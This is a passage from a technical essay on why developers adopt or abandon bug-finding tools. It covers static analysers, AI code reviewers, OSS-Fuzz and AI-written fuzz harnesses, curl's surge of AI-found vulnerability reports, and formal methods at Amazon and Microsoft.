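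Managers get bonuses when the problems they measure decrease, and their own bosses may understand little beyond the chart. A better analyser reports more problems, so it can cost the manager who bought it a bonus. Some of Coverity's customers never upgraded, which guaranteed that the number of reported problems would fall. Others avoided upgrading before a meeting or a release. Avoiding upgrades before a release was most common at companies that used the tool to decide whether the release could go ahead, and it delayed the extra findings until after the decision they might have changed.

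A manager who reported the number of errors fixed, rather than the number outstanding, would have reported 1,200 both before and after the upgrade. When the tool found more than about 1,000 errors, many companies instead recorded these as a baseline and fixed only new ones. Bessey and colleagues consider this fairly rational, because editing code that nobody has touched for years may break it.

### What developers complain about

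*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 20 developers. Sixteen worked at a large company, and four were graduate students with industry experience. Participants discussed tools they had used, worked through an analyser's warnings while thinking aloud, and suggested or sketched a better design for the tool. Those whose own work was confidential ran FindBugs on an open-source project.

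All 20 participants thought static analysis was worthwhile, but 19 complained that tools didn't explain enough about what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do instead. Seventeen had problems with customising the tools, and 14 disliked the output, including the false positives and too many warnings. Some said they would mind the false positives less if the output were easier to work through. One participant, Jordan, wanted more options than "ignore", such as marking a warning as harmless now but something that might matter later.

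Christakis and Bird ran a much larger survey, inviting 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers and receiving 375 responses. Respondents ranked unwanted checks that were on by default as the worst thing about using analysers, followed by bad warning messages and then false positives. "Misses too many issues" came second to last of 15. The ranking supports Coverity's emphasis on clear messages. It also suggests that many of the warnings developers dismiss are correct but about something they never wanted checked, such as a naming convention their team doesn't use.

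False positives get the most attention from researchers. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026), a review of work on security analysers, finds that over two-thirds of the papers it covers mention false positives, nearly twice as many as mention poor output, the next most common complaint. These figures show how many papers mention a problem, not how many developers stop using a tool because of it.

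### Colleagues and bosses

Only 9% of Christakis and Bird's respondents had used an analyser and then stopped. Of these, 24% said their team no longer required it, 18% had moved to a team or company that didn't use one, and 21% couldn't find one that suited them. This group was only about 34 people, so the order of the reasons means little, but team policy clearly mattered to many of them.

Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues directly compared possible influences on adoption in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (2015). They surveyed developers at 14 companies about their tools for finding security faults. Of the 194 who answered the question about use, 130 said they never or almost never used any. To reach more users, the researchers then surveyed five mailing lists for security tools. They discarded 313 responses that had taken less than five minutes, many of which seemed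 to come from automated scripts, and kept 61.

The strongest predictor of use was agreement with the statement "I have seen what others do using security tools." Each step up a five-point scale of agreement multiplied the odds of using a tool by 4.46, which would raise a 20% chance to about 53%. The second strongest predictor was having superiors who expected developers to use the tools, with an odds ratio of 4.37. Working on software where security was very important came close to last, at 1.49. When the researchers put all 39 statements into one model, seeing others use the tools was still the strongest predictor, at 3.69.

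An anecdote from Coverity fits this result. A networking company laid off 110 people a week after agreeing to buy Coverity's product. Some of them suggested the tool to their new employers, which led to four more sales.

But the survey can't show that watching colleagues causes people to adopt a tool. Developers who already use security tools have more reason to watch others use them, and all the figures are self-reported. The sampling is also a problem because nearly half the users, but only two of the non-users, came from the mailing lists. People who join a mailing list about a tool may differ from other developers in many ways, including how often they see the tool in use.

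Understandable output was a fairly weak predictor, with an odds ratio of 1.96, although almost everyone Johnson and colleagues interviewed complained that output was hard to understand. The two studies covered different stages of tool use. Johnson and colleagues interviewed people who had used static analysis, whereas many of Witschey and colleagues' respondents had little experience with the tools' messages. Colleagues and bosses may get someone to try a tool, while the quality of its warnings affects what they do with it afterwards.

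### Where answers and behaviour part

Microsoft's developers said they would most like to see warnings in their code editor, then in build output, with code review further down the list. But at Google and Facebook, engineers who had ignored warnings elsewhere acted on them in code review. Showing warnings in the editor may work even better, but a company that relied on developers' stated preferences might not have tried code review.

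They also said they would tolerate few false positives. 90% would accept a rate of 5%, but only 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%. Yet Coverity sold its analyser to hundreds of companies with a target false positive rate of just under 20%. Perhaps developers tolerate more than they say, or perhaps the people who buy an analyser tolerate more than the people who use it. Developers may also misjudge the rate they face. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), a case study of one Java application, found fewer false positives from security analysers than its researchers had expected from the tools' reputation.

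Christakis and Bird compared what developers wanted an analyser to check with the causes of 256 incidents from early 2016, each of which required an on-call engineer to repair one of 17 Microsoft services. Reliability errors caused 65% of the incidents, but developers ranked reliability only ninth. They ranked security first, though security errors caused few of the incidents.

One possible explanation is that developers didn't expect analysers to catch reliability errors. Only 30% thought an analyser could have caught the ones they encountered. But only 47% thought so about security errors, and they still ranked those first, so low expectations can't be the whole explanation. The developers may also have been right to rank security first, because a security fault can cause no incident for years and then do more harm than many crashes.

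Records of behaviour can mislead too. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) treats any warning that developers left unaddressed as "non-actionable". Its researchers acknowledge that some developers may never have seen the warnings, because their projects didn't regularly run the two analysers used in the study. Researchers can only tell a dismissed warning from an unseen one by recording what the developer saw or asking them about it.

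### When a missed fault costs more

Not all developers put a low false positive rate first. When Christakis and Bird made Microsoft developers choose, 49.3% preferred fewer false positives even if the tool missed some real issues, and 50.7% preferred to find more real issues. This seems inconsistent with how few of them complained about missed issues, though people can't easily complain about issues they don't know the tool missed.

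In security work, missed faults seem to matter more relative to false alarms. Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023) argue in *False negative* that their findings challenge long-held beliefs about what security analysers should prioritise. They interviewed 20 practitioners who used these tools, one of whom said of a missed fault, "that one is going to kill you". But in their preliminary survey, with 39 complete and valid responses, almost all respondents thought a flaw in their analyser would have at most a moderate effect, because they also relied on other tools or manual review.

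*Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* (O'Callahan, 2017) is a more informal account. As a student working on static analysis, O'Callahan learned that nobody would use a tool with many false positives. Later he noticed people in various projects "ploughing through reams of false positives" in case there were real issues among them. He quotes a user of a very expensive tool who complained that it missed obvious bugs and flagged harmless code at random, but thought it was worthwhile if it caught bugs that people missed.

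*Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?* (Umann and Porkoláb, 2025) reviews a survey of 175 users of security analysers. Most never changed the tool's settings, but those who did turned checks on more often than off. Umann and Porkoláb take this as a sign that security users, unlike users of general analysers, would rather have false positives than missed faults. The evidence is weak, because if a tool starts with few checks running, users will turn more on than off whatever they prefer.

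A team might accept a noisy tool if the faults it finds are serious enough. If one warning in ten is correct and each takes half an hour to check, the team spends five hours for every real fault it finds. That is worthwhile if the fault would let an attacker delete users' accounts, but not if it would cause a rare crash after which the program restarts itself. It also matters who does the checking. Facebook's security engineers worked through Zoncolan's doubtful warnings because that was their job, whereas a developer with a feature to finish would lose time to checking and might see little of the benefit.

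### Replies to AI reviewers

Developers also leave many review comments from AI agents unresolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three agents in 341 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

Marking a comment as resolved doesn't prove that anyone fixed the fault. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. A first repair rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, a second repair fixes that, and a later change elsewhere in the code lets zero through again. If someone marked the comment as resolved after the first repair, it would stay marked that way even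 when the function accepted zero. Alenezi tested the problem only on artificial code histories, so its frequency in real projects is unknown.

Developers often leave comments unresolved for reasons other than the comment being incorrect. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments from an agent. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the agent's advice but left the discussion open. In another 112, the developer said the code was deliberate. For example, one team rejected a suggestion to handle a missing value because it preferred the program to fail with an error. Developers called the comment incorrect in only 67 cases, or 14%.

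These numbers suggest that developers reject many comments for reasons other than the comment being wrong. But the researchers took their explanations at face value, so a programmer who wrongly told Coverity's engineer that C allows writing past the end of an array would have counted as correcting the agent. The discussions are also a small and unusual sample, because only about 7% of unresolved comments received a reply.

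Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that suggested a change they could apply directly and 64.6% of those that didn't. This fits Johnson and colleagues' interviews, in which developers asked for ready-made fixes. Clarity made almost no difference, but a language model had scored it, and a comment scored as clear may still confuse a programmer. Using all the features they measured, including length and type of explanation, Cynthia and colleagues could predict whether developers would act on a comment only slightly better than chance. They suspect that much depends on things they couldn't measure, such as the reviewer's authority and the circumstances of the project.

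## Fuzzing as a free service for open-source projects

Developers have less to dispute in a fuzzer's report than in a static analyser's, because the fuzzer reports a failure that has already happened and supplies the input that caused it. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has run fuzzers on open-source projects for free since 2016 and has found faults in about 1,000 of them. These projects have lacked people, first to write harnesses and later to fix the faults.

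### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they record which parts of the code each input reaches. An engineer supplies the harness and usually a few sample inputs. The fuzzer then repeats a short cycle, often thousands of times a second:

1. Pick a saved input and change it slightly, for example by flipping a bit or deleting a few bytes.
2. Run the program on the result.
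3. If the program crashes, save the input and report it.
4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the saved inputs. Otherwise, discard it.

Step 4 gets the fuzzer past checks that random data would almost never pass. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes. Four random bytes would be right about once in 4.3 billion tries (2^32). But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, a file with the correct first byte reaches the second comparison, which is new code, so the fuzzer keeps the file and works from it. If the fuzzer always works from its latest find and changes only one of the four bytes at random, each try has a 1 in 1,024 chance (1/4 × 1/256) of getting the next byte right, so it needs about 4,096 tries on average to get all four. If the program compares all four bytes at once, partly correct guesses reach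 no new code, and the engineer may have to supply a valid file to start from.

Engineers compile the program with sanitizers to catch memory errors that don't cause a crash, such as Heartbleed. Sanitizers add checks that stop the program as soon as an error occurs. The best known, AddressSanitizer, surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone and puts freed memory off limits for a while. If the program reads one byte past the end of a block, it stops and prints the location in the code. Sanitizers slow a program down, so engineers normally leave them out of the released version. They also catch only the kinds of error they check for. If a program sends a password to the wrong server without breaking any memory rule, the fuzzer won't detect it.

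### What a crash settles

When a fuzzer finds a crash, a developer can confirm the fault by running the program on the saved input. The developer can later use the same input to check a repair, and keep it in the project's tests to catch the fault if it returns. By contrast, when Coverity's engineers showed a customer a warning, someone had to follow the analyser's reasoning to see whether the fault was real.

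This only works if developers can reproduce the crash. For *The Human Side of Fuzzing*, Nourry, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) read 829 GitHub discussions and found 171 that described a difficulty with fuzzing itself. In almost 11% of those 171, developers struggled to reproduce a crash or a failed build, often because a crash occurred on only some runs.

The harness may also be at fault. If a library function expects text ending in a zero byte and the harness leaves that byte out, the function may read past the end and crash. A program that used the library correctly would never cause this crash. In April 2026 a team called FuzzingBrain reported an audit of 586 harnesses used by OSS-Fuzz. The team checked whether each harness was itself free of bugs, called the library's functions in the right order, used the public interface, and tested code that an attacker might actually reach. It submitted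 53 repairs and found 14 false positives. Repairing broken harnesses also exposed two library bugs, one of which had been in OpenSSL for 25 years.

In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026), who both work at Google, describe OSS-Fuzz's false positive rate as near zero. They don't say how they count false positives. The description is easy to believe if the term covers only reported crashes that didn't happen, but harder to believe if it also covers crashes that only a faulty harness could cause.

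Developers may also agree that a crash is real and still not care about it. One fuzzing user told Nourry and colleagues that fuzzers find "low priority edge cases that have no priority for developers" and complained that these cases block further fuzzing. If a trivial bug stops the program early, the fuzzer keeps hitting it and may never test the code that runs after it, so developers may have to fix a bug they would rather ignore.

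### How OSS-Fuzz divided the work

OSS-Fuzz accepts open-source projects that have many users or matter to the world's computing infrastructure. A project's maintainers write the harnesses and the instructions for building the code. Google runs the fuzzers on its own machines, reports each crash to the maintainers, and checks whether their fix worked. Maintainers don't have to buy computers or sort through a dashboard, and they hear from the service mainly when it finds a crash.

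Chang, Arya and colleagues reported in *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) that the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day five months after its launch. Google also announced rewards for projects that joined. The later figures below are OSS-Fuzz's own totals. The 2023 totals come from a record in the software index Ecosyste.ms, and the 2025 totals come from the OSS-Fuzz project page.

| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities |
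|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | over 1,000 | 264 (potential) |
| August 2023 | 1,000 | 36,000 | over 10,000 |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | 50,000 | over 13,000 |

Between the last two dates, the bug total grew by about 670 a month, while the rounded number of projects stayed the same. The 2023 and 2025 totals count bugs that OSS-Fuzz "helped identify and fix", so they are better evidence of use than a count of warnings would be. They leave out unfixed bugs, so they can't be used to calculate a fix rate to compare with Infer's.

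### Why Microsoft withdrew OneFuzz

Microsoft also offered fuzzing tools to outsiders, but withdrew them. Its first service, Security Risk Detection, closed on 25 June 2020. Microsoft explained that the industry was moving from audits by professional testers to automated testing by developers. That September, Microsoft released OneFuzz, which it described as an open-source tool for finding and fixing bugs at scale (Microsoft, 2020). A developer could use one command to start fuzzing on anything from a few virtual machines to thousands of processor cores.

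On 31 August 2023 the OneFuzz team announced plans to archive the public project within a few months, and two weeks later set a target date of 30 September. According to the notice in Microsoft's *OneFuzz* (2023), the tool had become "a significant internal platform" and the team was too small to serve both the open-source community and Microsoft's own engineers. Microsoft continued the internal version and lists the project as "Transitioned" rather than discontinued.

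OneFuzz's developers had two groups of users with different needs and chose the one inside the company, so this isn't a case of engineers rejecting fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz was less likely to face that choice because it existed solely to serve outside projects. OneFuzz also required more of outside users, who had to provide the machines and run the system themselves. The notice doesn't give the number who did, but if it was small, the decision would have been easier.

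### The shortage of harness writers

Google could provide computing for hundreds of projects but couldn't as easily provide harnesses, because each one depends on how a particular library works. For an image decoder, ten lines may be enough to pass the fuzzer's bytes to one function and release the result. For a library that manages network connections, the harness's author has to set up a connection, make calls in an order the library accepts, and decide what the fuzzer may vary. In Nourry and colleagues' survey of 106 fuzzing users, one wrote, "Writing a good fuzz target is hard, because it requires domain knowledge."

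The researchers found that some difficulties were more common than writing harnesses. Of the discussions about fuzzing itself, 18% concerned setting up, building or using a fuzzer, and nearly 13% concerned incompatibility between a project and a fuzzing environment. "Build systems are the devil," another user wrote. But the discussions came from OSS-Fuzz and the projects already in it, so a project whose maintainers never managed a first harness would not appear. The survey probably also underestimates the shortage of expertise, because it went to people already involved in fuzzing. Even among them, only 18% had more than five years' experience of fuzzing, while 74% had that much experience of software development.

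Someone also has to update a harness when the library's functions change, or the harness may stop building or test the wrong thing.

### Harnesses written by language models

In August 2023 Google announced that it was using language models to write harnesses. It divided the job into five steps: draft a harness, correct any errors that stop it compiling, run it briefly and fix obvious mistakes, run it for longer and find the cause of any crash, and fix the vulnerability. At first the models did only the first two. By January 2024 their harnesses were reaching new code in 160 projects, but for many others the models couldn't produce a working harness. Google then gave the models more information about each project, such as its function definitions and existing tests, and had them do the third and fourth steps as well.

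Google reported that by November 2024, AI-written harnesses had reached over 370,000 new lines of code across 272 C and C++ projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The harnesses found 26 new vulnerabilities. That is a small number compared with the 11,000 or more that OSS-Fuzz had helped fix in eight years, but these projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

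One of the 26 faults was in OpenSSL, where it had probably been for two decades. Google reported it on 16 September 2024, and a fix came out a month later. The fault let the program write outside its allotted memory, which can cause a crash or let an attacker run code. Its severity score was only 4.3 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2024), but the discovery is useful evidence of what earlier fuzzing had missed, because Google believes that none of the existing human-written harnesses could have found it.

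Another vulnerability was in cJSON, a library that reads JSON data. The function that contained it already had a human-written harness. Running every line of a function doesn't test every combination of settings and earlier events, so a second harness that calls the function differently can still find faults. For the same reason, the 370,000 newly covered lines may still contain some.

AI-written harnesses can also produce many worthless crashes. In two weeks, FuzzingBrain generated 472 harnesses for 58 libraries used by the Chromium browser. The team reported 30 vulnerabilities and discarded another 52 crashes after checking them. Without those checks, the libraries' maintainers would have had to separate the real vulnerabilities from the worthless crashes.

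### Patches to go with the crashes

Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that finding more vulnerabilities gives maintainers more work, because a project gains no security until somebody writes a fix. On 29 July 2026 they announced that OSS-Fuzz would try to write fixes too. When it finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, it passes the crash details and the relevant code to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. The agent looks for the underlying cause and writes a patch. Google then checks that the patched code compiles, no longer crashes on the saved input and still passes the project's tests.

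These checks don't guarantee that the patch fixes the bug. A patch could block the one input that caused the crash but still let similar inputs trigger the same bug, and the project's tests might not catch this. Google's engineers also review every patch before a maintainer sees it, but Kilian and Ingram describe this as a temporary measure for the trial phase. Google doesn't send patches to projects that restrict AI-written code, and other projects can opt out.

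The announcement gives no figures for how many patches maintainers have accepted. A good patch would save them much of the work, but they have to understand it before merging it. At Meta, engineers accepted about a quarter of an AI agent's repairs in 2025, though CodeMender has the advantage of starting from a crash it can reproduce.

### curl and the flood of correct reports

curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. OSS-Fuzz tests it continuously, and its maintainers also fuzz every proposed change. In July 2026 they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, announced the break in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), after what he called "huge pressure" over the previous four months.

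In 2025, people used AI to write reports of nonexistent flaws and sent them to curl's bug bounty, which paid for real ones. So many arrived that curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. From March, however, the reports were mostly sound, and curl received more of them than ever. In April, Stenberg said 15–16% of reports turned out to be vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, before the junk reports arrived. A larger share than before also identified ordinary bugs.

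Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who were only after money, but it can't explain why the number of reports then rose. Better AI models are a more likely cause. When Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects had noticed the same change, people from more than twenty projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had.

By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Someone had to check each report and judge its severity. If it was valid, they also had to write a patch, find when the fault entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the person who reported it. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this and worried about his own health and his teammates'. He wanted companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers.

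The July break tested whether those companies were worried. Customers with paid support contracts kept full service throughout, which gave other commercial users a reason to sign up, but none did. The maintainers went back to reviewing features and improving documentation, and Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by October they had 22 vulnerabilities to announce in a single release.

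One of the 22 was among the worst flaws in curl for years. A malicious server could make curl use memory it had already freed and, under rare conditions, run the attacker's code. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's AI-based OSS Scanner and reported it on 15 September with everything needed to reproduce the failure. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts recount that the maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the release forward by two weeks. They could hardly ignore the many minor reports when another serious flaw might be among them.

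OSS-Fuzz had been testing curl for years without preventing this flood, partly because sanitizers can't detect most of the flaws. By November 2026, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language would have prevented 14 of them. Most of the other 67 were probably logic errors, which don't break memory rules, so sanitizers can't detect them. An AI model can find some of these errors by comparing the code with its comments or with an internet protocol's specification.

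Most of the flaws are minor. Stenberg complains that AI models try combinations of curl's options that nobody is likely to use, then treat any unexpected result as a vulnerability. Attackers also seem to use few of the flaws AI finds in other software. The security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI's help and could confirm attacks using only 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) notes that evidence of attacks often emerges long after a flaw becomes public, so the share may rise.

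On 26 October the curl project began asking people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Projects normally keep a vulnerability secret until a fix is ready. Stenberg accepted that the policy gives attackers more time to exploit these flaws, but saw no way to avoid that with the people available. He also began setting a higher bar for what counts as a vulnerability.

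The maintainers still wanted to know about faults, and at the end of October one of them enrolled curl in OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic modelled on OSS-Fuzz. On 5 November it sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a way to reproduce the problem and many with a suggested patch. The maintainers judged them as follows:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
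| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The precision of this batch is 91% (41 of 45) if any real problem counts as correct, but 11% if only vulnerabilities count. The patch suggested in the last finding would have created the vulnerability described there. Some of the other suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. When Stenberg described the results, eleven of the bugs were still open. He thought it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

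## Formal methods at Amazon, Microsoft and elsewhere

Formal methods can rule out faults that fuzzing might miss for years, as happened with curl, but they have usually required far more work by experts.

Engineers use formal methods in three main ways. They can check a design before anyone writes the code, as Amazon does for its storage systems. They can check finished code against a set of chosen rules, as Microsoft did for device drivers. Or they can prove that a whole program does exactly what its specification requires, as a research team did for an operating-system kernel called seL4. The third takes by far the most work, but a design check can't catch mistakes in the code, and checking chosen rules leaves out any behaviour that no rule covers.

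### A model checker at work

A model checker is a program that explores every state a design can reach and looks for one that breaks a required property. Suppose two processes, A and B, must never edit the same file at once. The designer gives them a shared flag, which is either free or taken, and each process repeats three steps:

1. Check the flag, and continue only if it is free.
2. Set the flag to "taken" and start editing.
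3. Stop editing and set the flag to "free".

At any moment a process is waiting, ready (it has seen that the flag is free but hasn't yet set it) or editing. With two processes and a flag, there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conceivable states. The checker starts with both processes waiting and tries every possible next step by either one. It soon finds a sequence that ends with both editing:

| Event | A | B | Flag |
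|---|---|---|---|
| Start | waiting | waiting | free |
| A checks the flag | ready | waiting | free |
| B checks the flag | ready | ready | free |
| A sets the flag | editing | ready | taken |
| B sets the flag | editing | editing | taken |

Ordinary tests could easily miss this, because it happens only if B checks the flag in the brief gap between A's check and A's next step. The designer can fix it by merging the first two steps, so that nothing can happen between them. The processes can then reach only three states: both waiting, A editing, or B editing. None breaks the rule, so the checker has proved that the new design obeys it.

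That rule is a safety property, which limits what the system may do. A liveness property states what must eventually happen, for example that every waiting process gets to edit. The corrected design doesn't guarantee this, because A could take the flag again every time before B checks it. The model checker would report the problem only if the designer had included the liveness property in the check.

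The number of states grows quickly with the number of processes. Ten processes using the first design would have 118,098 conceivable states (3^10 × 2). Real systems have many more, so engineers check simplified models.

### TLA+ at Amazon

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, have used model checking since 2011. They write their designs in TLA+, a mathematical language created by Leslie Lamport. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) explains how this began.

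Chris Newcombe was unhappy with the bugs that remained in systems he had designed and reviewed. At first he didn't consider formal methods, because he shared the common view that they suited only tiny problems. He changed his mind after the researcher Pamela Zave used a formal specification language to find serious bugs in Chord, a well-known design by a group at MIT. He then tried to persuade his colleagues to use formal methods, but they had almost no time for new methods without a pressing need.

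The need arose with DynamoDB, a database Amazon launched in January 2012. Tim Rath, who created its system for copying data between data centres, had already tested it extensively and written informal proofs. He learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a bug that could lose data, and the shortest sequence of events that triggered it had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it.

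Newcombe and colleagues list these results for some of the more complex systems:

| System | Part modelled | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
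| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager | Shared data structure | 223 | More confidence, but a missed liveness bug |
| Lock manager | Replication | 318 | 1 bug |

The engineers missed the liveness bug because they hadn't checked liveness.

One of the S3 cases began with a known bug, which had surfaced only after months of testing. Bogdan Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and the model checker then found the bug in seconds. He already knew the bug existed, so finding it proves little by itself, but the checker also showed that the fix his team had designed and reviewed didn't work.

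Newcombe presented TLA+ to other engineers in a talk called "Debugging Designs". He and his colleagues described it as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and initially avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". Immediately after the talk, an S3 team asked for help. It had been considering writing its own program to explore the possible behaviour of a network algorithm, which TLA+ made unnecessary. Engineers who had only just learned the language taught others. By 2015, when *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* was published, seven teams had used TLA+ on a total of ten systems, and managers were setting aside time for it in their annual plans.

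Newcombe and colleagues wrote that engineers at every level could get useful results from TLA+ after two to three weeks, sometimes studying only in their own time. But many of these engineers had chosen to learn it. Kemerer had warned of the same problem with volunteers in trials of CASE tools. Brooker and Desai (2025) report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ when Amazon extended formal methods beyond the first teams. They blame its resemblance to mathematics, which most programmers find less familiar than ordinary code.

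Since 2019 Amazon has developed P, an alternative to TLA+. In P, an engineer describes a system as a set of state machines that send each other messages, which is how many of Amazon's developers already think about their services. The S3 team used P to check a difficult change that made newly written data immediately visible to every reader, and removed several design bugs early. TLA+ remained in use. Amazon Web Services reported in 2023 slides that the company's code repositories held more than 100 TLA+ models, though some may be old.

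Formal methods also let engineers make systems faster. A team that modelled part of the Aurora database found a way to cut the network round trips needed to commit a transaction from two to 1.5. Managers can measure a speedup more easily than the benefit of catching a bug before it reaches customers, which may have helped TLA+ and P keep their support.

### From the design to the running code

Engineers at Amazon usually asked how they knew that the code matched the checked design. Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we do not know," but argued that a correct design was still worth having, because code that faithfully implements a broken design will almost certainly be broken.

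Amazon has since narrowed the gap between specifications and running code. In 2023 the P team built PObserve, which checks logs from a running system against the behaviour that the system's P specification allows. Engineers can use it in tests and in production, but it can find a fault only after the faulty behaviour has occurred.

Engineers checked ShardStore, the software that stores S3's data on disk, using what Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* calls lightweight formal methods. Developers wrote specifications, then tested the code against them with generated inputs and simulated failures. They gave up the certainty of a proof in return for a check they could use throughout development.

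Amazon proves some code correct, mainly at security boundaries. Cedar is its language for rules about who may access what. The Cedar team wrote one version of the software in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof tools, and proved various security properties of it. Customers use another version, written in Rust. The team gives both versions the same inputs and compares the results. When programmers change the Rust version without meaning to change its behaviour, they can repeat the comparison without writing a new proof. To change the behaviour, the team must also update the Dafny version and its proof.

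For Firecracker, which runs customers' virtual machines, engineers instead used a tool called Kani to prove properties of the Rust code itself, so there is no second version to go out of date. A change to the code may still break the proof. Brooker and Desai give no figures for how much work it takes to keep either proof current.

### Microsoft's driver checker

Microsoft Research began the SLAM project in early 2000 to check automatically whether a C program uses an external library correctly (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004, *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*). Its main use became checking device drivers, the programs that let Windows operate hardware such as printers and network cards.

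One rule for drivers is that they must alternate between taking and releasing a lock. Suppose a driver takes the lock if a number x is positive, does some work without changing x, and then releases the lock if x is positive. SLAM first makes a simplified copy of the driver that ignores x, so each condition can be true or false. In this copy, the driver can release a lock that it never took. SLAM then checks whether the real driver could do the same, and finds that x would have to be both positive and not positive. It adds "x is positive" to the copy and checks again, and this time no path breaks the rule. The copy allows everything the real driver can do, so the real driver can't break the rule either. A tool that stopped after the first check would have reported a false positive.

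Windows drivers suited this method well. Many use the same interface, so the Windows team could write a rule once and check it on thousands of drivers. Most of the rules concern the order in which a driver calls certain functions, and SLAM can often check that while ignoring most of the driver's data. Drivers are also fairly small. The largest of 100 drivers in one run had about 30,000 lines, while SLAM couldn't handle programs with hundreds of thousands.

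In 2002 Microsoft formed a team in its Windows group to turn SLAM into a product, Static Driver Verifier (SDV). The team supplied the rules and a simplified model of Windows for the driver to run against. A driver developer only had to supply the driver's build script, and SDV showed a path through the code for each rule the driver broke.

Writing the rules was harder. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011) quotes a senior manager's complaint that "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." In 2007 the team wrote guidelines and taught two software engineers with no background in formal verification to write rules. Later, summer interns wrote rules too, and every intern's rules found real bugs. Experts in formal verification wrote only 60 of the more than 210 rules in SDV 2.0, released in 2009.

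For drivers built on Microsoft's older framework, 90% of the defects SDV 2.0 reported were real. The figure was 98% for the newer framework, probably partly because its designers developed the interface and the rules together and tried to redesign the interface when they couldn't express a rule naturally. A false alarm rate of 2% to 10% is about what Google requires of warnings in code review.

Microsoft made SDV a required check for its own drivers during the development of Windows 7. Developers ran it after all the other tools, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Microsoft fixed them all. Other companies were under less direct pressure to fix what SDV found, and SLAM's developers had no reliable data on those companies' drivers.

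### Why Microsoft retired an accurate tool

Microsoft has since stopped supporting SDV and dropped it from the driver kit for Windows 24H2, according to the tool's documentation, *Static Driver Verifier Concepts*. The replacement is CodeQL, a static analysis tool from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. CodeQL treats code as a database that engineers query for particular patterns.

According to Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, the driver kit team chose CodeQL over SDV because GitHub has a dedicated team to maintain CodeQL, developers can write and improve queries themselves, CodeQL works on more kinds of driver project, and the team wanted to balance its resources. Inaccurate warnings were not among the stated reasons. The team admitted that CodeQL couldn't yet match SDV's checks or user experience and couldn't read SDV's existing rules, some of which the team planned to rewrite.

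As with OneFuzz, Microsoft gave up SDV, a working tool, partly because of the effort of supporting it. Ready-made rules made SDV easy for driver developers to use, but Microsoft had to maintain an analyser that served only one kind of program. Microsoft still requires driver makers to use static analysis. *CodeQL and the Static Tools Logo Test* requires anyone who submits a driver for Windows certification to run CodeQL and fix any violation that Microsoft labels "Must-Fix".

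### What a full proof cost

An operating system's kernel is the part with complete control over the computer. Researchers proved that the C code of one kernel, seL4, always behaves as its specification requires, and first published the result in 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered all but the 1,200 that start the system. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of C it covered.

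According to the team's paper, *seL4*, designing and writing the kernel took about two and a half person-years, including the specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 on work specific to seL4 and nine on reusable tools and methods. The team expected a proof for a similar kernel to take six person-years.

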